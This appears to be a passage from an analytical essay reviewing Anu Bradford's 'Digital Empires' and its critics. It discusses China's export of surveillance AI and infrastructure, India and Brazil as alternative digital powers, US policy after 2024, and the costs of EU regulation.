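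Huq thinks Bradford neglects this kind of agency. He says *Digital Empires* treats African nations as "hapless objects of Chinese power" and points to regulation that its focus on great powers leaves out. The African Union, for example, adopted its own convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, while its headquarters ran on Chinese equipment. African governments also use Chinese technology for their own purposes. Nyabiage, in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa*, describes authorities in Nairobi, Lusaka and Abuja using Chinese systems and credit to monitor public spaces and fight crime.

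Bradford acknowledges in her Knight essay that many governments welcome Chinese infrastructure as a route to development, and she cites Erie and Streinz. Huq's complaint about her emphasis is still fair, because in her cases she discusses what China gained at length and says little about what the host countries did next.

Cohen instead objects that Bradford looks at too narrow a range of Chinese technology. Chinese companies grew by serving people without credit cards or credit histories, so they developed payment systems, alternative forms of credit and online access to public services. Cohen thinks this prepares them well to serve people in poorer countries who are only now coming online. Alibaba links its overseas shopping and finance businesses to special trade zones that the Chinese government built. Such companies gain influence through services people use every day, a kind of influence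 Bradford calls private power and attributes mainly to the United States. If Cohen is right, counting only networks and cameras underestimates China's reach.

### Which governments buy surveillance AI?

Judging whether Pakistan is typical requires data from many countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on the global trade in surveillance AI and compared it with trade in other advanced technologies. They found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology, and more likely to get it from China, especially after unrest at home.

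An earlier version of the study by Beraja and colleagues found no similar political pattern in China's exports of other frontier technologies or in American exports of AI. This helps rule out the possibility that autocracies just prefer to trade with China or just buy more AI. Something about Chinese surveillance technology in particular seems to attract them. One likely reason is that Chinese companies became good at facial recognition by serving their own government and using the large datasets it gives them access to.

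These findings support Bradford on who the customers are. The timing also supports Erie and Streinz, since a government that buys after protests is probably acting on its own fears. Imports coincide with a wider decline in the quality of a country's institutions, but it is harder to tell whether they cause it, because a frightened government might buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time. We also can't tell from a sale of surveillance AI whether the buyer adopted any Chinese law.

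### Cloud services, open models and diplomacy

The Digital Silk Road has since moved further into AI. New Kerala (2026), citing a report by Asia Times, describes a new phase of Chinese investment in Pakistan that prioritises AI, cloud computing and surveillance over heavy infrastructure. Huawei had already signed a memorandum on a cloud data centre there, according to Data Center Dynamics. Cloud services fit Bradford's argument better than cameras because the supplier may keep running the system for years after the sale. A ministry that rents computing from Huawei depends on the company every day, and moving its records and software elsewhere would be expensive.

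Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, extend the reach of Chinese technology while creating less of the dependence that Bradford describes, unless a Chinese cloud provider also hosts them. A company in Nairobi that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines needs no Chinese network, loan or maintenance contract. DeepSeek cannot switch off that copy or see what people ask it. The company may want the next version, but changing models is usually much easier than replacing a phone network. Open models add no regulatory power by themselves, because the developer's legal duties apply only in China, even when the models keep some of their political slant abroad.

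China's diplomacy comes closer to regulation. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. The 2023 initiative calls for countries that supply AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of those that receive it, and for developing countries to have a larger voice. The emphasis on sovereignty continues an older theme. In *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, Carrozza (2025) found from Chinese-language texts that official discourse presents the Digital Silk Road as a vehicle for "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should govern its own part of the internet.

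Sovereignty determines who may make the rules, but not what the rules should be. The EU, by contrast, gives other countries a reason to write privacy laws like its own, because it judges whether their laws are adequate before letting personal data flow there freely. Erie and Streinz found that China had not used legal instruments in this way to influence how other countries govern data. China would begin to add regulatory power if it made cloud contracts or membership of a new organisation conditional on Chinese-style filing or labelling duties. But a government that had joined because China promised to respect its sovereignty could cite that promise as a reason to refuse.

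## Does dividing the world into three empires hold up?

Two years after *Digital Empires* came out, the *Heidelberg Journal of International Law* (ZaöRV) published three reviews of it with a reply from Bradford. Two of the reviews examined how much of her three-empire scheme still applied now that Donald Trump had returned to the White House. Cohen and Huq had questioned the scheme on other grounds, beginning with the number of empires.

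### India, Brazil and Africa

Cohen describes India as a fourth digital empire under construction. It has more people than any other country and more Facebook subscribers than the United States, and it has resisted both American and Chinese companies. In 2016 its telecoms regulator rejected Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave Indians free access to apps the company had chosen. India has repeatedly refused to join the Digital Silk Road because its projects favour Chinese firms over local ones. It has also banned more than 300 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

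India has also built its own public digital systems. Aadhaar gives people a biometric identity number, and the India Stack, a set of software interfaces, lets public agencies and companies check those identities and offer services such as payments. Cohen thinks this could become an alternative to the Chinese systems offered abroad. She also finds that India fits none of Bradford's labels. Its Supreme Court has set out a rich theory of privacy, private companies build many of the services, and the government uses rules from 2021 to make American platforms remove posts that criticise it.

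Tuchtfeld (2025) added the example of Brazil, where judges have taken on the platforms, in *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires*, part of the Heidelberg symposium. In 2019, Brazil's Supreme Court opened an inquiry into false news and attacks on its members. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who came to lead the inquiry, demanded the removal of thousands of posts. When X, formerly Twitter, blocked some material only for users in Brazil, he ordered the company to remove it worldwide. He later banned X in Brazil for defying removal orders. Tuchtfeld expects European policymakers to learn more from Brazil than from China, because Brazil is a democracy with strong courts. He also notes that two European projects, EuroStack and the Deutschland-Stack, already use the India Stack as a reference.

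Huq makes a similar complaint about Africa, which will probably have a quarter of the world's people by 2050 and should then be able to make its own regulatory demands. He points out that the African Union's convention combines cybersecurity, electronic transactions and data protection in a way that mostly does not follow EU law.

In her reply, Bradford accepted that a fuller account would have covered more countries, and blamed her "limited bandwidth". But she was not ready to say that India or Brazil had a global reach comparable to that of the three empires. On the evidence her critics offer, she is probably right. Two European projects that take India as a model amount to far less than the worldwide reach of American platforms. Africa's future population goes some way towards giving it market size, but that is only one of Bradford's five conditions.

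Adding a fourth empire would not change Bradford's answer about China much. India's government orders platforms to delete criticism, which looks like the state-driven model, but it also keeps Chinese apps and networks out, so it would be wrong to count its content rules as a Chinese export. In Brazil, de Moraes tried to control what X showed people in other countries, which China's generative AI measures do not attempt.

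### Ideas or interests?

Bradford explains each model by what a government believes about markets, the state and individuals. Huq thinks this leaves out who holds power and what they want. He also sees a tension in her argument, because she uses fixed beliefs to explain what governments do, yet expects democracies to abandon the market-driven model after a series of scandals at technology companies.

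Huq's main evidence comes from the United States. Military spending helped create Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for making semiconductors. The US government has also used its hold over payment systems and communications networks against rivals, which a belief in free markets does not explain. The treaties that began European integration in the 1950s were about markets and did not mention individual rights. Huq adds that the EU can more easily adopt strict digital rules because it has few large technology companies to object. Enforcement is also weak. He cites figures from the campaign group noyb that about 85% of complaints under the GDPR were still undecided five years after it took effect.

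Huq proposes replacing Bradford's models with the idea that each power's digital policy serves an elite that spans government and business. In the United States, officials and companies depend on each other. In China, the Communist Party dominates and cares more about its own survival than about the companies.

Bradford's 2025 reply to the Heidelberg reviewers did not address this argument. Her best defence is that she only claims to identify central tendencies, so US subsidies or spyware in Greece and Hungary do not refute her. Huq grants this but objects that a claim that can accommodate any exception is hard to test. His objection is fair, but his own account has a similar weakness, because after the fact one can usually find some elite that benefits from a policy.

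The two explanations lead to nearly the same prediction about China. Huq observes that the EU gains little when another country copies its laws, and the same reasoning applies to Beijing. If Kenya wrote China's labelling measures into its own law, no Chinese company would earn anything, whereas a contract for a data centre brings revenue and perhaps some leverage. China's interests therefore give it a reason to put more effort into exporting infrastructure than rules, and Bradford's model lacks such a reason. Those interests also explain why China's AI rules apply only within its borders, because the party's survival depends on opinion at home.

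Huq doubts that European rules matter much once other forms of power are involved. He imagines a small country that must choose between a European privacy rule and Chinese subsidies, and expects it to choose the subsidies. In practice, such a country can often have both. At least 57 countries owe debts to Chinese state creditors, but Huq considers it uncertain whether the Belt and Road Initiative has given China more influence over their domestic policies.

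### A privacy law with several purposes

Huq also reads Bradford as assuming that a country must give up one of the three models to adopt another. This is a little unfair, given her remarks about overlapping layers, but her prediction that democracies would move from the market-driven to the rights-driven model does make the models sound like alternatives.

Huq's best example of a mixture is China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It borrows terms from the GDPR but, as Bradford says, only as far as this suits the party. Huq relies on the legal scholar Mark Jia, who argued that the law's central purpose is to make the party-state more legitimate by presenting it as the main protector of people's privacy. Chinese citizens were angry about the abuse of their data, and the law gave them some protection against companies. A law can therefore extend people's rights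 while strengthening an authoritarian government.

The case also shows that borrowed wording may be weak evidence of influence. One of the world's largest countries adopted European wording without European limits on state surveillance, and a democracy could borrow just as selectively from China's AI rules.

Huq still finds the state-driven model the most persuasive of Bradford's three categories. He thinks its stated aims are ordinary, since nearly every government wants growth and social order, but that China stands out for how often it uses digital tools on the whole population for political control. He draws on the political scientist Minxin Pei, who traced this practice back through the Leninist party to an imperial system of household registration and policing. Before digital surveillance was widespread, the authorities were watching about 3.5 of every 1,000 people.

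Pei concluded that digital repression on this scale is feasible only in China, because it depends on a large, well-funded security bureaucracy that existed before the technology. If he is right, the features that make Bradford's label accurate also make the model hard to export. A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras still needs its own officials to watch the screens and act on what they see. Islamabad, where half the cameras stopped working, fits this view.

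### The American model after 2024

The reviewers in Heidelberg were more concerned with what had happened to the United States. Tuchtfeld argued that the Trump administration had become a "very concrete incarnation" of digital authoritarianism. He pointed to the Department of Government Efficiency, initially led by Elon Musk, whose engineers took over government databases containing health and financial records. Statements by its officials suggested they wanted to combine these into one repository covering everyone in the country. He called the result an odd variant of the state-driven model, because companies were anticipating the president's wishes though no law compelled them to.

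Bradford had described American companies resisting government surveillance through lawsuits and minimal compliance. Tuchtfeld went too far in thinking that such vertical battles between companies and the government had ended in the United States, and with them a check on the government. In an interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), Bradford noted that antitrust cases against the technology giants were continuing. She also said that Microsoft had kept a public policy employee whom the administration wanted it to fire.

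*Tech Companies in the Digital Wars* (Di Stefano, 2025) traces the change at Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for regulation in 2018 and 2020, when scandals had damaged the company's reputation. In January 2025 he announced that he would work with Trump against foreign governments, and accused Europe of "institutionalising censorship". Di Stefano concludes that Meta supported European-style rules while it was weak and attacked them once it had an ally in Washington. This matters for the Brussels Effect because a company may comply abroad only as long as its political position requires it.

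Bradford admitted in her reply that she had not predicted such a change in American politics. She wrote the book while the Biden administration was moving closer to Europe. But she pointed out that the book had already noted Washington's turn towards Chinese-style restrictions.

### The cost of Europe's rules

In the third Heidelberg review, *Taking Empires Seriously*, Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) discussed Europe and deliberately left Trump aside. They argued that the EU can keep its position only if people inside it think the benefits of its rules justify the drawbacks. Those drawbacks are hard to foresee, because much European digital law tries to prevent harms that nobody has yet measured, and each new rule can have unintended effects. They also imagined other regions developing similarly large markets with looser standards, which would force the EU to choose between losing business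 and weakening its rules. The United States has promoted one looser alternative to the GDPR, a system of cross-border privacy rules that Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others have joined.

Bradford agreed with much of this and added that the GDPR is relatively more expensive for small companies and so has helped the largest ones. Since Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported on Europe's competitiveness in 2024, EU leaders have asked whether their model is still economically viable. She thought this loss of confidence might be a greater threat than American pressure. Yet she rejected the idea that Europe must choose between rights and innovation, and blamed its weak technology sector on a fragmented market, scarce capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent.

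None of this would lead another country to adopt Chinese rules. The alternative Reichman and Purnhagen describe is American-backed, and they do not list China as a member. A government that finds the GDPR too expensive has little reason to prefer China's system of filings and security assessments.

### Has China gained most?

Di Stefano nevertheless names the Chinese model as the ultimate beneficiary. She argues that Trump has weakened the market-driven model by moving towards state control, while American companies are undermining the rights-driven model with his support. That leaves China's approach looking like the most effective way for a government to control technology companies. Bradford called the conclusion "alarming to many" but did not say whether she agreed with it.

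This is plausible as a claim about reputation. A government that has watched Meta defy Brussels may well admire how Beijing disciplined Alibaba. But Di Stefano's evidence concerns Meta, Washington and Brussels, and she identifies no country that has since copied a Chinese rule or bought more Chinese equipment. She also assumes that China gains whatever influence the other two models lose, but governments that trust the United States less may turn to India or Europe, or build more for themselves.

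China has not made much effort to win over Europe, either. Noah Barkin, an adviser at the research firm Rhodium Group, said in a May 2026 Carnegie Europe podcast with Bradford, *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, that Beijing saw Europe as weak and divided and expected it to make the concessions. In his view, two recent Chinese decrees, on supply chains and on jurisdiction beyond China's borders, threatened retaliation against Europeans who reduced their dependence on China. The decrees show that Chinese law can reach foreign companies, but they do not concern AI, and they work by threat, which Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect excludes.

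### What Bradford now says about China

By 2026 Bradford saw the three models converging on the state-driven one. "Everyone is playing Beijing's game now," she told Capgemini Research Institute. The United States was subsidising chip factories, restricting exports and taking stakes in companies, and Europe had adopted industrial policies too. She still considered the three empires distinct. The United States remained reluctant to regulate privacy or AI, and China kept its censorship and tight control of data and platforms.

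"Playing Beijing's game" could mean adopting China's industrial policy or adopting its AI rules. Huq had noticed a similar ambiguity in Bradford's claims about Europe, where democracies might be copying EU laws or merely regulating more. Every example Bradford gives of convergence on China concerns industrial policy. A government can buy shares in a chipmaker without holding developers responsible for their chatbots' political content. Rivalry with China explains these policies at least as well as admiration does. In her two 2026 interviews, she names no government that has adopted China's AI rules.

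Her view of Europe has changed more. She told the institute that "the high-water mark" of European regulatory leadership had passed. A company that applies the strictest standard everywhere might now be punished for it in another country, and some companies may have to run separate versions for each region. Huq and Cohen had argued that technology makes it easier to run separate versions, while Bradford's new reason for doing so is political. The same threat of punishment would make it riskier for a company to apply Chinese content rules abroad.

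She also mentioned that China was making gains around the world with open-source AI. This fits awkwardly with her division of powers, because people who choose a Chinese model for its price or quality are choosing a product, much as they do with WhatsApp. Völkerrechtsblog's *Call for reflectiÖns on “Digital Empires”* (2025) lists DeepSeek as exported infrastructure, alongside chips and the Digital Silk Road. That stretches the term, because a downloaded model creates little dependence. Like Alibaba's overseas services, open models fit better under private power.

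### An alliance without the United States

*Digital Empires* ended with the hope that the United States and the EU would settle their differences and lead the world's "techno-democracies" against China's digital authoritarianism. Huq was sceptical because governments under geopolitical pressure usually become less protective of rights. He was right to doubt the alliance, though it broke down largely over European regulation of American companies, which is not quite the reason he gave.

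The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) found that Trump had increasingly exploited Europe's dependence on the United States in his trade war, including to resist taxes on technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe’s Resistance to Big Tech Matters for the Future of Democracy* describes visa restrictions on foreign officials whom Washington accuses of "censoring Americans" and a reported instruction to US diplomats to campaign against the Digital Services Act. Bradford told Carnegie Europe that Europeans now also had to fear losing American security guarantees. At a US-China summit shortly before that discussion, both governments seemed to be trying to stabilise their relationship.

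Bradford wrote in 2025 that a cohesive coalition of the United States and the EU no longer seemed achievable. She has kept the idea of an alliance but changed its members, and in May 2026 she named Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as Europe's partners. The following month she published *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (Bradford, 2026) in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, arguing that Europe was in a strong position and should use it to create a new kind of international cooperation.

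So far there is more evidence of trade than of a common digital policy. Barkin cited EU agreements with India, Australia and the South American bloc Mercosur, but a trade agreement does not by itself create shared AI rules or a joint offer to countries considering Huawei.

Such an offer would affect China more than other measures would, if Bradford is right that China's influence comes mainly from infrastructure. The smaller alliance could compete in mobile networks without American help, because Ericsson and Nokia are European. Cloud computing would be much harder, since European companies rely on American providers. The allies would also have to match the loans from Chinese state banks that helped Huawei win customers.
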